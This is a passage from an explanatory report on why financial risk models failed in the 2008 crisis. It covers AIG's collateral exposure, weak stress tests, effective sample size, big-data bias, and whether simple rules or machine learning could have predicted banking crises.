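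The contracts could cost AIG cash long before a default, because the buyer of the protection could demand collateral if the market price of the insured tranche fell. If AIG had insured a $1 billion tranche and traders came to value it at 70 cents on the dollar, AIG might have to hand over as much as $300 million at once, even if the tranche later paid in full. AIG had sold protection on about $78 billion of CDOs backed by mortgages and other securitised debt, so each 10% fall in their prices could lead to demands for up to $7.8 billion. Gorton's model was not designed to measure this risk, and AIG knew this.

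In August 2007 Cassano said it was hard to imagine any reasonable scenario in which AIG would lose "one dollar" on these contracts. According to the Lowy Institute, he still defended them in 2010, telling the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that there would have been few realised losses, if any, had AIG kept them. *AIG in Hindsight* (2015) points out that this defence assumes prices fell only because of a temporary shortage of buyers. The failure of so many top-rated CDO tranches from 2006 makes that doubtful, although AIG had stepped back from the market before many of those CDOs appeared.

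Even if Cassano was right about defaults, AIG did not have enough cash to wait for the tranches to pay. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York listed the margin calls among the company's problems in August 2008, along with heavy investment losses from its securities lending. More data on defaults would not have shown AIG how much collateral it might owe, because that depended on the terms of its contracts and how far prices could fall.

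The executive's recollection is some evidence that a data-rich model made people overconfident. But it is one unnamed person's account, and the executive credited Gorton's work in general. Cassano may have been influenced by Gorton himself, his conclusion or the fees rather than by the amount of data behind the model.

### Mild stress tests

Many banks used stress tests alongside value at risk to estimate their losses in a bad scenario. A stress test can include events that have never happened, but only if someone is willing to choose a severe scenario. UBS based its tests on historical statistics and rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

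Some years before the crisis, officials of the Bank of England and Britain's financial regulator asked a group of banks what stresses they tested, and the stresses turned out to be very mild. Haldane recalls one banker explaining that staff had no incentive to show their managers anything worse, because in a severe shock they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. The other bankers stared at their shoes. This is one anecdote, but if the banker was right, banks would have run mild tests however good their data was.

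A test designed by supervisors also gave no warning. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which by mid-2008 held or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of home loans. From 2002 it required each company to hold enough capital to survive ten years of falling house prices and extreme interest rates. Three prominent economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting this standard was "effectively zero". Both companies reported more capital than the rule required in all 24 quarters it was in force. The government took them over in September 2008, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

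In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) reconstructed part of this test for ordinary thirty-year fixed-rate loans, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its default model from a sample of loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. Even when Frame and colleagues gave the model the actual path of house prices and interest rates, it predicted that only about 0.5% of the loans on the companies' books at the end of 2007 would default within two years, but about 2% did.

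They then repeated the estimation every quarter, using only the previous seven years of data. This roughly halved the errors after 2006, mainly because the effect of a small down payment had grown. In the data from before 2000, a borrower who initially owed more than 90% of the house's value was about four times as likely to default as one who owed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the ratio was 16. A third version of the model added credit scores, paperwork, unemployment and house prices by county. Unemployment and local house prices improved the forecasts most, while credit scores and paperwork made no significant difference.

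By law, the companies had to hold capital equal to at least 0.45% of the loans they guaranteed. The table shows when each version of the stress test would first have required more than that.

| Default model | With OFHEO's house-price scenario | With house prices falling as they did after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | third quarter of 2008 | fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | fourth quarter of 2007 | about the start of 2007 |
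| Re-estimated, with added variables | second quarter of 2007 | third quarter of 2006 |

The last column depends on hindsight, because nobody at OFHEO knew how far house prices would fall. OFHEO's own scenario copied house prices in Texas and neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993. In that scenario, prices rose slightly for the first two and a half years and fell by 11% from peak to trough, compared with almost 18% in the crisis. New loans become more likely to default during those first years, so the scenario was especially mild for them. The middle column, which doesn't use hindsight about prices, suggests that newer data and a better model would have given warning three to five quarters sooner.

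That would have been useful, but it would have come late, because house prices had peaked in the spring of 2006. The test also counted only loans the companies already had, and more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Even the improved version, if run in 2005, would have implied that the companies could survive the coming bust with no capital. Frame and colleagues did not believe this result and attributed it to the test's omission of future loans.

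The data for a better model existed, but OFHEO had strong reasons to keep the old one. It had to publish its test in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it, so every change required a slow public procedure. It was also a weak agency. Congress set its budget each year, and the two companies spent more than $170 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Frame and colleagues suspect that OFHEO's staff avoided changes that might hurt the companies.

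### Exposures that nobody could add up

Another explanation is that banks lacked the most basic data, a list of what they owned and who owed them money. Senior managers at UBS never received a concise overview of the bank's total subprime holdings. They saw only net figures, which left out any position that counted as hedged. In August 2007 the bank had 173.8 billion Swiss francs invested in the American mortgage market and 66.1 billion in positions that would gain if that market fell. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the bank's systems produced plenty of information but no early warning. A figure for the face value of the super senior tranches would have been more useful than any refinement of value at risk.

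Other banks had similar trouble. In October 2009 the Senior Supervisors Group, made up of supervisors from seven countries, published *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008*, which drew on interviews and firms' self-assessments. A summary by IIA Netherlands (2009) lists ten areas that needed improvement, including computer systems and the ability to add up risks across a firm. The group's chairman, Rutledge (2009), put more emphasis on funding in *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis*. Many firms had borrowed too much against their securities and had not expected lenders to withdraw. Banks may have exaggerated the role of computers in their self-assessments, since computers are easier to blame than their own judgement, but the Swiss findings suggest that the problems with computer systems were real.

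In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, issued principles known as BCBS 239. They require large banks to be able to gather accurate and complete figures on their risks quickly, including in a crisis. The committee's 2023 report, published seven years after the deadline for compliance, covered 31 of the world's most important banks. Only two complied fully, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. On a scale from 1 to 4, the banks' average score had risen by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022. In January 2026 the Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* reported that some banks still struggled to produce special reports at short notice, particularly during crises. Obstacles included old computer systems and data scattered across subsidiaries.

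Even a bank with perfect records would have known only its own position. UBS had bought protection on some of its CDOs from specialist bond insurers, but its staff did not take into account that falling CDO prices would also weaken the insurers. To judge how safe that protection was, UBS would have needed to know what else the insurers had promised and to whom. Gorton (2008) thought that the chain of securities and derivatives built on subprime loans had hidden the location and size of the risks from most investors. According to Haldane, a bank would have needed a map of the whole network of contracts between financial firms to understand the consequences of Lehman Brothers' failure, and even the authorities did not have one.

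## Would more data have corrected the models?

Larger loan files would have helped the rating agencies distinguish risky loans from safer ones. But they would have revealed little about how many borrowers would default in a national housing bust, because loans made in the same few years all go through the same economic conditions. Statisticians can measure this limit with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as a set of related ones.

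### Why 2.8 million loans can be worth only 100

Suppose a modeller wants to estimate the long-run default rate of some type of loan from *n* loans made in one period. Count each default as 1 and every other outcome as 0. Let each outcome have variance σ², and let any two outcomes have the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

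Var(average) = (*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²) / *n*² = σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

The average of *m* independent loans has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

As *n* grows, *m* rises toward a ceiling of 1/ρ, which is 100 if ρ is 0.01. The 250,000 loans behind the 1996 version of LEVELS would then be equivalent to 99.96 independent loans, and the 2.8 million that Standard & Poor's never used would be equivalent to 99.996.

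This ρ is the correlation between defaults, which is lower than the copula's correlation between scores. For loans with a 5% chance of default, a default correlation of 0.01 corresponds to a copula correlation of about 0.04. If the copula correlation is 0.20, the default correlation is almost 0.06, and the ceiling drops to about 17 loans.

If the true default rate is 5%, an estimate from 100 independent loans has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. A modeller who treated all 2.8 million loans as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.013 points, nearly 170 times too small. Real loan files contained more information than the formula suggests, because loans from different years and cities are less closely related than it assumes, but still far less than the same number of independent loans would have.

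Election forecasters face the same problem, because polls in different states can all err in the same direction. In November 2016, HuffPost gave Hillary Clinton a 98% chance of becoming president, while Nate Silver's website gave her 64.9%. Silver told a critic at HuffPost that failing to understand how risks are correlated had also helped cause the financial crisis (Fortune, 2016). Clinton's loss can't settle which forecast was better, but 98% is hard to justify if the polls might share their errors.

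### Which data would have added information

A modeller needs loans that have been through different economic conditions to learn more about the average default rate. The table keeps ρ at 0.01 within each period and assumes that the periods are unrelated.

| Loan file | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 250,000 loans from one period | 100 |
| 2.8 million loans from one period | 100 |
| 10,000 loans, 1,000 from each of ten periods | 910 |

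Ten independent periods of housing data are hard to find, because a housing cycle can last a decade or more. An analyst at the end of 2005 had about 34 years of records without a full-year national fall in house prices. If the chance of a fall in any year is *q* and the years are independent, the chance of 34 years without a fall is (1 − *q*)³⁴, which is still 5% when *q* is 8.4%. So the analyst could not rule out a risk of about 8% a year, or more than one in three over five years. The real uncertainty was even greater, because house prices move slowly and neighbouring years are therefore related, and data on millions more loans from the same years would not have reduced it.

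Data from more regions helps up to a point. If defaults have a correlation of 0.02 within a region and 0.005 between regions, the effective sample size with many loans in each of *R* regions is 1 / (0.005 + 0.015/*R*). Data from one region is as informative as 50 independent loans, and data from ten is as informative as about 154. No number of regions can raise this above 200, because they share a national economy.

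Modellers had regional busts to study. One told interviewers from Duke University (2020) about sharp falls in house prices in California, New England and the oil-producing Southwest. The data contained no national fall, so the most severe test the modeller could point to was California in 1991. Modellers could have applied California's bust to every region at once, but the regional data could not show how likely a nationwide bust was.

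Data from other countries could have shown that house prices can fall nationally in a rich country, as they did in Britain, Sweden, Finland and Japan in the early 1990s. Those busts would have been a poorer guide to the behaviour of American subprime borrowers, who had different loans and lived under different laws.

The actuary Parr Schoolman, writing for the Society of Actuaries, noted that analysts typically used loan records going back only to 1998. They thought earlier loans were less relevant because small, thinly funded lenders had since given way to large companies with automated credit checks. This was a reasonable concern, but it left them with data that included no sustained fall in house prices.

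Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, blamed the failure of risk models in general on the years their data covered. He told Congress on 23 October 2008 that the "whole intellectual edifice" of modern risk management had collapsed in the summer of 2007 (Greenspan 2008, *Testimony of Dr. Alan Greenspan*). He said the data in its models had generally covered only the past two decades, "a period of euphoria". He believed that models fitted to periods of stress would have led to much higher capital requirements and left the financial world in far better shape.

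Greenspan's explanation works well for value at risk, which depends heavily on the years an analyst chooses, but less well for mortgage models. OFHEO's stress test included a regional bust and still failed, and the Massachusetts model with a bust in its data did worse than the one without. Greenspan also had an interest in blaming the data, because he had run the central bank for most of those two decades. Even so, he called worldwide demand for subprime securities, supported by unrealistic ratings, the core of the problem.

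Greenspan (2010) later put less faith in better forecasts. He concluded that regulations that require a forecast are likely to fail, and that banks should instead have to hold more capital, liquid assets and collateral.

### What a larger loan file can improve

Comparisons between loans are different, because much of the shared risk cancels out. Suppose a modeller divides loans from one period into two groups of *m* loans and compares their default rates. If every pair of loans has the same correlation ρ, whether or not they are in the same group, then

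Var(difference) = 2σ²(1 − ρ) / *m*

This variance keeps shrinking as *m* grows. With a default rate of about 5%, splitting 250,000 loans into two equal groups gives a standard error of 0.087 percentage points for the difference in their default rates. With 2.8 million loans, the standard error falls to 0.026 points. The extra data makes the comparison more than three times as precise, though it barely improves the estimate of the average.

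The larger file helps most with new or unusual loans. If a new type makes up 0.2% of each file, the smaller file contains 500 examples and the larger one 5,600. Suppose the model predicts that 10% of these loans will default, but 12% do. The standard error is about 1.3 points with 500 loans and 0.4 points with 5,600, so this two-point gap could easily be chance in the smaller file but is very unlikely to be chance in the larger one.

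Raiter and Stein were therefore mostly right about different things. A larger data file helps analysts find errors about particular types of loan, which was Raiter's concern, but it shows little about how high losses would be in a severe bust, the worry Stein described in his interview with the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

This also helps explain why Stein's group still underestimated losses after adding data from the crisis. The crisis added millions of defaults but only one national bust. Running more simulations would not have helped either, because a million scenarios instead of 1,250 would only have given Moody's a more precise estimate of the distribution it had already assumed.

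If Standard & Poor's had used the larger file, it would probably have demanded more credit enhancement for the worst pools. That might have discouraged some of the worst lending, as Raiter believed, but most AAA bonds would still have had too little protection against a national housing bust.

Even a comparison between two groups of loans can mislead if the groups react differently to a bad economy. In the earlier copula example, highly correlated loans defaulted less often than the others in ordinary years but far more often in very bad ones. A modeller with data only from ordinary years would wrongly rank the highly correlated loans as safer, however many loans the data covered.

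Raiter's team was also looking for other kinds of data. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (Raiter 2010) describes meetings with the company's economists about adding local economic indices to the model, and with its corporate analysts about scoring the firms that guaranteed the accuracy of loan files. Both groups agreed that the work would improve the ratings but said they lacked the staff for it. Local economic data did improve the later reconstruction of OFHEO's model, so adding such data might have helped more than adding loans from the same boom.

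Large datasets can also show how lending changed over time. Davis and Larson combined several sources, including records of every loan on the books of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and found that mortgage risk had already risen in the 1990s. They summarized risk with a "stressed default rate", which describes how loans would perform in bad conditions. A modeller in 2000 could have seen many of the same changes in lending, but would have had much less evidence of how much damage those changes could do.

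### How a large sample can make a wrong answer look certain

A large dataset can also be unrepresentative. Harford (2014), in *Big Data*, describes how the Literary Digest, an American magazine, tried to forecast the 1936 presidential election by post. It aimed to reach 10 million people and counted 2.4 million replies, which showed Alfred Landon beating Franklin Roosevelt by 55% to 41%. Roosevelt won by 61% to 37%. George Gallup, who reportedly interviewed about 3,000 people, came much closer. The magazine took its addresses from car registrations and telephone directories, which over-represented the rich, and Landon's supporters were also more likely to reply.

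Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, worked out how much such a bias costs. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of a sample average is exactly

error = *r* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

where *f* is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and *r* is the correlation between that quantity and being in the sample. A good random sample keeps *r* extremely close to zero. The formula is pure algebra and needs no assumption about how the data came about, as long as the recorded values are true.

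From a large survey of the 2016 American election, Meng estimated that *r* was about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump. Even with a bias that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Someone who calculated the margin of error in the usual way would think the estimate was extremely precise. Meng calls this false confidence, which grows with the amount of data, the Big Data Paradox.

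The subprime loans described earlier show the same effect. About 2 million loans from 1999–2004 had a first-year default rate of 4.60%, and 1.5 million loans from 2005–2006 had a rate of 9.28%. The rate across all 3.5 million was 6.6%, so an estimate from the earlier loans alone would be two percentage points too low, even though they make up 57% of the total. In Meng's formula, *r* is about −0.09, almost twenty times as strong as in the election. A random sample of about 150 loans from the whole period would typically have been as accurate as the 2 million earlier loans.

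A pollster can try to reach the people missing from a survey, but nobody in 2004 could have sampled the loans of 2006, because they did not exist yet. The usual margin of error for the 2 million loans, about 0.03 percentage points, applied only to loans like those already made, so it did not measure how wrong a forecast for the 2006 loans might be.

### The dispute over correlation and causation

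Three years after his article on the crisis, Cukier published *Big Data* with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, an Oxford professor of internet governance. They argue that society will have to give up some of its "obsession for causality" and accept simple correlations instead. "Correlation" here means any statistical pattern that helps with prediction, not just borrowers defaulting together. The claim is more modest than it sounds. In a passage quoted in Peters's *From Outraged to Open-minded*, they write that correlations may not explain why something is happening, but they reveal that it is happening, and "in many situations, this is good enough".

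Dan Borge, who had designed an early system for measuring risk across a whole bank, cited the crisis as a reason for caution about big data in banking in Banking Exchange's *Buzz Word Alert*. He argued that a retailer like Amazon can rely on correlations because customers' tastes are fairly stable and mistakes cost little, while in banking correlations seldom last. Borge had once commissioned a study of which kinds of loan default together, to help him choose a safer mix. The results looked useful until he asked about the previous five years, when the correlations were "completely different". He dropped the project, and he warned that more data "may not help at all".

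His story is good evidence that such correlations can be unstable, but it also shows that more data can reveal the instability, since he discovered it by looking at five more years. The crisis is also an awkward example for his argument, because the agencies had set the correlations in their CDO models largely by judgement rather than by trusting patterns in big data.

Harford raises a more precise objection, though his article doesn't discuss the crisis. His example is Google Flu Trends, which used internet searches to track flu in the United States. Its engineers let software choose from 50 million search terms, without a theory of why any of them should be related to flu. The system worked for several winters, then estimated the spread of flu-like illness at nearly double the true level. Alarming news stories may have led healthy people to search for symptoms, or Google's search suggestions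 may have changed what people typed. Harford concludes that correlation without causation is fine for predictions in a stable environment, but not when the world is changing or people want to change it.

Conditions in subprime lending kept changing, partly because lenders responded to the models. But knowing what caused defaults solved only part of the problem. Lehman's analysts understood the causes well but still misjudged how likely a bust was, which can't be determined from a theory of why borrowers default.

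The journalist Timothy B. Lee blamed the way people used data. In *Seduced by Data in the Financial Industry*, Lee (2010) compared Wall Street to Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who relied on statistics to run the Vietnam War. Lee wrote that both had confused large amounts of data with knowledge. Investors judged loans from a distance, while the people closest to the borrowers had reasons to make the numbers look good. Lee's description fits the false entries in the loan files, but he offers no direct evidence that investors' trust came from the amount of data.

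A reader objected that lenders had barely begun to use data, and that phone records and shopping habits would reveal who was a bad risk. Lee replied that credit scores had probably still distinguished better borrowers from worse ones. The problem was that models built in a rising market could not predict default rates after the bubble burst. More data of the kind the reader suggested might well have improved the ranking of borrowers, but it would not have fixed this problem, because it would not have included another housing bust.

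Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who worked at a hedge fund during the crisis, argued in *Nate Silver confuses cause and effect, ends up defending corruption* (2012) that a corrupt financial system had produced the bad models, so better mathematics could not repair the system. In the Harvard Gazette's *Don't trust that algorithm* (2016), she recalled building a better risk model for credit default swaps, contracts that insure against default, and finding that nobody wanted it. This is first-hand evidence about one firm, and she had not worked at a rating agency. If she is right about the agencies too, they would also have ignored better data.

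In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil (2017) explains that statistical systems need feedback to correct their mistakes. Google can show two versions of an advertisement to ten million people each and see which gets more clicks. But a mortgage lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was good, and in a boom even a bad loan may be repaid.

Defenders of data-based methods reply that the samples and assumptions were at fault, and that better use of data can expose problems in both. Schoolman recommended including periods of stress in the data, testing what happens if correlations rise, and telling users how little a short record can reveal about rare events. In *Big Data needs Big Model*, the statistician Gelman accepts that large data sets are rarely random samples, and argues that they need a model linking them to the question being studied. He and his colleagues surveyed Xbox users,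 who were very unrepresentative of voters, about the 2012 presidential election. After adjusting for the differences, they produced estimates close to those of leading poll analysts.

That success was possible because the make-up of the electorate is fairly well known. Mortgage modellers had no such benchmark for the borrowers and house prices of the next few years. Gelman acknowledges that someone with complete data for 2013 would still have to predict how people behave in 2014. Still, some of the mortgage models' faults were visible in existing data, which showed loan quality steadily declining and small down payments having a growing effect.

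Cukier seems never to have returned to the claim about 2008, but he did move closer to his critics. In 2021, he, Mayer-Schönberger and Francis de Véricourt published *Framers*, a book about mental models, the simplified pictures of the world that people use to imagine what might happen. Penguin, its publisher, describes the book as showing "the limits of data" and praises people's ability to envision new realities. Modellers who had never seen a national housing bust in their data would have needed that ability to take one seriously.

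## Did anyone predict the crisis, and can machine learning do so in hindsight?

In November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. *Answering the Queen* (Fouliard, Howell and Rey, 2020) reports two replies. Luis Garicano, an economist at the school, told her that at every stage someone had been relying on somebody else. In 2009 the British Academy, Britain's national body for the humanities and social sciences, replied in a letter. The Academy blamed a "psychology of denial" in financial and political circles, where people believed that "financial wizards" had found clever new ways to manage risk. Above all, it blamed a failure of "collective imagination" among many bright people, who had not understood the risks to the system as a whole.

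The letter is only an opinion, but if its diagnosis is right, more data would not have helped most economists. Some people did see the danger, and several of them used very little data.

### Investors who bet against mortgages

Robert Shiller's series of American house prices has one figure for each year from 1890 to 2004, 115 in all. Those figures were enough to show that the boom was far outside past experience, but not to show when prices would fall. In 2005 Shiller warned that a fall could bankrupt households and then financial firms.

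Paolo Pellegrini, an analyst at John Paulson's hedge fund, used a shorter series in much the same way. According to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Greatest Trade Ever* (2009), Pellegrini found that house prices had risen by 1.4% a year above inflation between 1975 and 2000, and by more than 7% a year over the next five years. He concluded that they would have to fall by almost 40% to return to their trend. The two growth rates alone imply a fall of about 24%, because five years of growth at 7% instead of 1.4% would leave prices 31% above the trend.

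Michael Burry, a former doctor who ran the fund Scion Capital, read the legal documents that described the loans behind each bond. The documents were available to every buyer, but few people read them. In Michael Lewis's account, *The Big Short* (2010), Burry noticed that lenders were making more and more loans on which borrowers at first repaid no principal. He looked for the bonds with the worst loans and, in May 2005, began to buy insurance against their default.

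Investors who made large profits on such insurance may not have thought a crash was likely. Suppose it costs $2 a year for three years to insure a $100 bond that would become worthless in a crash. The investor pays $6 and receives $100 if the crash comes, so the bet is worth making if the chance of a crash is above 6%. Lehman's analysts, who gave their meltdown scenario a 5% chance, would have needed to be only slightly more pessimistic to make the same bet.

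### Two mortgage models at UBS

Doug Lucas, who analysed CDOs at UBS, compares a small model with a very large one in stories.finance's *The 2007-08 Subprime Mortgage Meltdown, Personally*. This is one person's account, and Lucas based his forecasts on the small model, so he had a reason to favour it.

Lucas's colleague Tom Zimmerman had been warning about mortgages since 2005. His model forecast a mortgage pool's lifetime defaults by adding the defaults so far to those he expected among borrowers who were behind on their payments, then multiplying the total by a factor that depended on the pool's age. For a one-year-old pool the factor was five, because lifetime defaults had historically been five times the first year's. If 20 of 1,000 loans had defaulted after a year and he expected 20 more from the late payers, the forecast would be 5 × 40 = 200 defaults, or 20% of the pool.

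By 2008, UBS's senior managers no longer believed their risk department's mild forecasts, but they did not accept Zimmerman's either. They hired about six statisticians and physicists, who rented a supercomputer and fitted a model to millions of data points. After a month, the team presented its work to the bank's mortgage staff. The executive in charge of buying loans objected that the model predicted fewer defaults among borrowers with higher credit scores, when in his experience those borrowers defaulted more often.

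Lucas thinks both were right, because lenders had offered looser terms to people with higher scores. The table uses invented default rates to show how this can happen.

| Borrowers | Default rate with strict terms | Default rate with loose terms | Share with loose terms | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High credit score | 10% | 30% | 80% | 26% |
| Low credit score | 20% | 40% | 20% | 24% |

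The team's model handled this correctly because it included the loan terms. The data caused more serious problems. Many of the loan files contained false entries, especially for loans that later defaulted. Older risky loans usually had one weakness, such as a small down payment or no proof of income, while newer ones combined several. Suppose that ordinary loans default 5% of the time, that a small down payment raises this to 15%, and that missing proof of income raises it to 10%. A loan with both weaknesses would default 20% of the time if the risks add up, but 30% if they multiply. The team had no records to show which was true, and none from a period when house prices were falling so steeply.

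Lucas says Zimmerman's forecasts proved much more accurate, though he gives no figures for the team's. He plausibly explains that payment records already reflected the effects of the false entries, the combined weaknesses and the falling prices, so Zimmerman didn't have to model each of them. But Zimmerman's method worked only once loans had started to go bad, so a lender could not have used it to decide which loans to refuse. Zimmerman also had to adjust it when borrowers could no longer refinance.

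Even Zimmerman was too optimistic. In late 2007 he expected subprime loans from 2006 to lose 19.7%, slightly more than the 19% that Moody's used as its extreme case. He roughly doubled his loss estimates during 2008. Lucas used Zimmerman's figures in December 2007 to forecast that the top tranches of mortgage CDOs would lose 43% on average. He presented this forecast to Pellegrini and Paulson, who had made $15 billion for their clients that year, and Paulson called it ridiculously optimistic. In 2012, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia put the comparable losses at 67–76%.

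### Foresight or luck?

Few people remember an investor who bet on a crash that never came. If 1,000 investors each pick one of 20 possible disasters at random to bet on, and one of those disasters happens, about 50 of them will seem to have predicted it. Pellegrini and Burry probably weren't just lucky, because the bonds failed for the reasons they had identified. Still, one correct bet is weak evidence of whether someone could predict the next crisis.

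Detailed predictions can be better evidence, though they can also come true by chance. In February 2007 Zimmerman named six subprime bonds, all at the bottom of the BBB range, that he expected to default. Over 80% of the BBB mortgage bonds that Moody's rated in 2006 later failed. If Zimmerman's bonds were typical of that group, six chosen at random would have had at least a one-in-four chance of all failing (0.8⁶ = 0.26).

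His April 2008 list is harder to attribute to luck, because it included 35 subprime bonds still rated AAA. Just under 10% of the AAA mortgage bonds from 2006 failed, so a random list of 35 would have contained three or four failures. Lucas considers all of Zimmerman's default predictions prescient. But by April 2008, many months of missed payments had shown which pools were in trouble.

### A warning sign that fits in a spreadsheet

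A fairer test applies one fixed rule to many countries and counts its false alarms as well as its successes. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) does this with data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, a period with 50 banking crises. Its rule puts a country in the "red zone" if, over the past three years, debt relative to the size of the economy has grown faster than in 80% of all cases and asset prices have grown faster than in two-thirds of them. The paper applies the rule separately to business debt and share prices, and to household debt and house prices. A "yellow zone" has lower cut-offs for both debt and price growth.

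| Rule | Warnings with a crisis in the next three years | Crises with a warning in the previous three years | Other years with a warning in the previous three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 34 of 75 (45%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 11% |
| Household red zone | 42 of 114 (37%) | 21 of 44 (48%) | 16% |
| Either red zone | 61 of 170 (36%) | 32 of 50 (64%) | 21% |
| Both red zones | 15 of 19 (79%) | 7 of 44 (16%) | 3% |
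| Either yellow zone | 103 of 515 (20%) | 41 of 50 (82%) | 59% |

A rule that catches more crises also gives more false alarms. But even the least reliable rule in the table does much better than chance, since the risk of a crisis within three years is only about 7% when debt and asset prices are growing normally.

The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. After accounting for how many other countries were overheating, Greenwood and colleagues estimated that the American risk of a crisis rose from 31% in 2002 to 51% in 2006. A bank could not have used these estimates to identify which bonds to avoid. If it had stopped buying mortgages at the first warning, it would have given up about five years of profits.

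The rule uses one debt figure and one price figure for each sector, country and year, fewer than 5,000 numbers in all. The loan file for New Century's single deal was about 70 times as large. In Harvard Magazine's *Predicting Financial Crises* (2021), Robin Greenwood says the pattern "jumps out at you" without any fancy analysis. The pattern appears only when debt and prices are combined, because debt growth alone is a weak predictor.

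### Does machine learning do better?

Greenwood and colleagues chose their own cut-offs, but a machine-learning program can search for cut-offs and combinations by itself. Researchers usually compare such programs with an older method called logistic regression, or logit. It estimates the probability of a crisis as

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …))

where each *x* is an indicator such as credit growth, and *a* and each *b* are numbers chosen to fit past crises. In this basic form, each indicator adds to the sum in the exponent independently of the others. A decision tree instead asks a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether credit has grown quickly and then whether long-term interest rates are below short-term ones, so it can find dangerous combinations. Because a single tree easily fits accidents in the data, researchers often average hundreds of them.

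*Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods in research that began at the Bank of England. The models used 12 indicators for 17 rich countries between 1870 and 2016 to try to identify the two years before each of 49 crises. When each model was set to catch 80% of those years, the best averaged-tree model gave false alarms in 18% of ordinary years, compared with 31% for the logit.

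Crises are so rare that even an 18% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. The data contain 95 pre-crisis observations and 1,154 others, each for one country in one year. A model that catches 80% of the pre-crisis observations and wrongly flags 18% of the others gives 76 correct warnings and about 208 false ones. Only about 27% of its warnings are correct, compared with about 18% for the logit.

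Those tests also let the models learn from later events. The researchers repeatedly divided the observations at random into five groups, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth. A model could therefore learn from Spain in 2007 and then be tested on predicting the crisis in the United States. In a stricter test, they trained the models only on earlier years and scored them on 1946–2016. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random pre-crisis year than to a random ordinary year, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A neural network scored 0.83, the averaged trees 0.81 and the logit 0.79. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. For 2004–2016 alone, the trees and the logit both scored 0.87.

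Beutel, List and von Schweinitz had less success with machine learning. In their quarterly data from after 1970, logit consistently made better forecasts than a set of machine-learning models, according to Bluwstein and colleagues. The likely reason is overfitting, in which a flexible model matches past crises closely by learning details that don't recur. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that a machine-learning model in 2005 would have given a much better warning than logit.

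Fouliard and colleagues used far more indicators (244), many of them versions of the same series. They combined the forecasts of 26 models and adjusted each model's weight as results came in. In simplified form, a model's weight is proportional to e^(−*ηL*), where *L* is its total past error and *η* controls how fast the weights change. If *η* is 1, a model whose total error is 3 points lower than another's gets about 20 times as much weight.

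For France, the models first learned from data up to mid-2001, which included a crisis in the early 1990s. The estimated risk rose sharply at the start of 2005, three years before the next crisis. The combined forecast scored 0.98 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. When the researchers used only figures available at the time, they had to drop the housing, credit and national income data, and the score fell to 0.84. A simple average of the 26 models scored 0.54 on that test, so weighting the models made a large difference. In *Machine Learning for Financial Crises*, his comments on an earlier draft, Diebold (2019) called the work very impressive because its results largely held up with only the data available at the time.

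With revised data, the scores were 0.92 for Britain, 0.84 for Germany and 0.77 for Italy. But each country had only one main crisis to predict, and different models gave the warning in different countries. Fouliard and colleagues did not report forecasts for Spain or for the United States, where the crisis began, because the data included no earlier crisis in either country for the method to learn from. They also acknowledge that their method can't predict a type of crisis that has never happened.

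Newer research uses machine learning to study what comes before the debt booms. *Quantifying Minsky Cycles* (Ristolainen, 2026) tests the economist Hyman Minsky's idea that long periods of calm encourage risky borrowing. Ristolainen trained a program to forecast economic growth in 18 countries from public information, and it did better than every individual forecaster in a survey. The predictable differences between its forecasts and theirs provided a measure of misplaced optimism. Ristolainen then trained another program to estimate this optimism from Wall Street Journal headlines, which extended the measure to 78 countries and back to 1903.

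Rising optimism predicted booms in lending to companies that sell mainly in their own country, which earlier research had linked to crises. Optimism also tended to peak long after the last major crisis. These findings support Minsky's idea, but they are not a direct forecast of crises. The estimates for early decades are also uncertain, because the program was trained on surveys that began only in 1991.

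### Too few crises and too much hindsight

All these success rates are imprecise because there were so few crises. The two red zones together caught 32 of 50 crises, or 64%. If the crises were independent, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the crises began together in 2007 or 2008, which makes the effective sample size smaller than 50. The 79% rate for countries in both red zones comes from 15 correct warnings about only seven crises.

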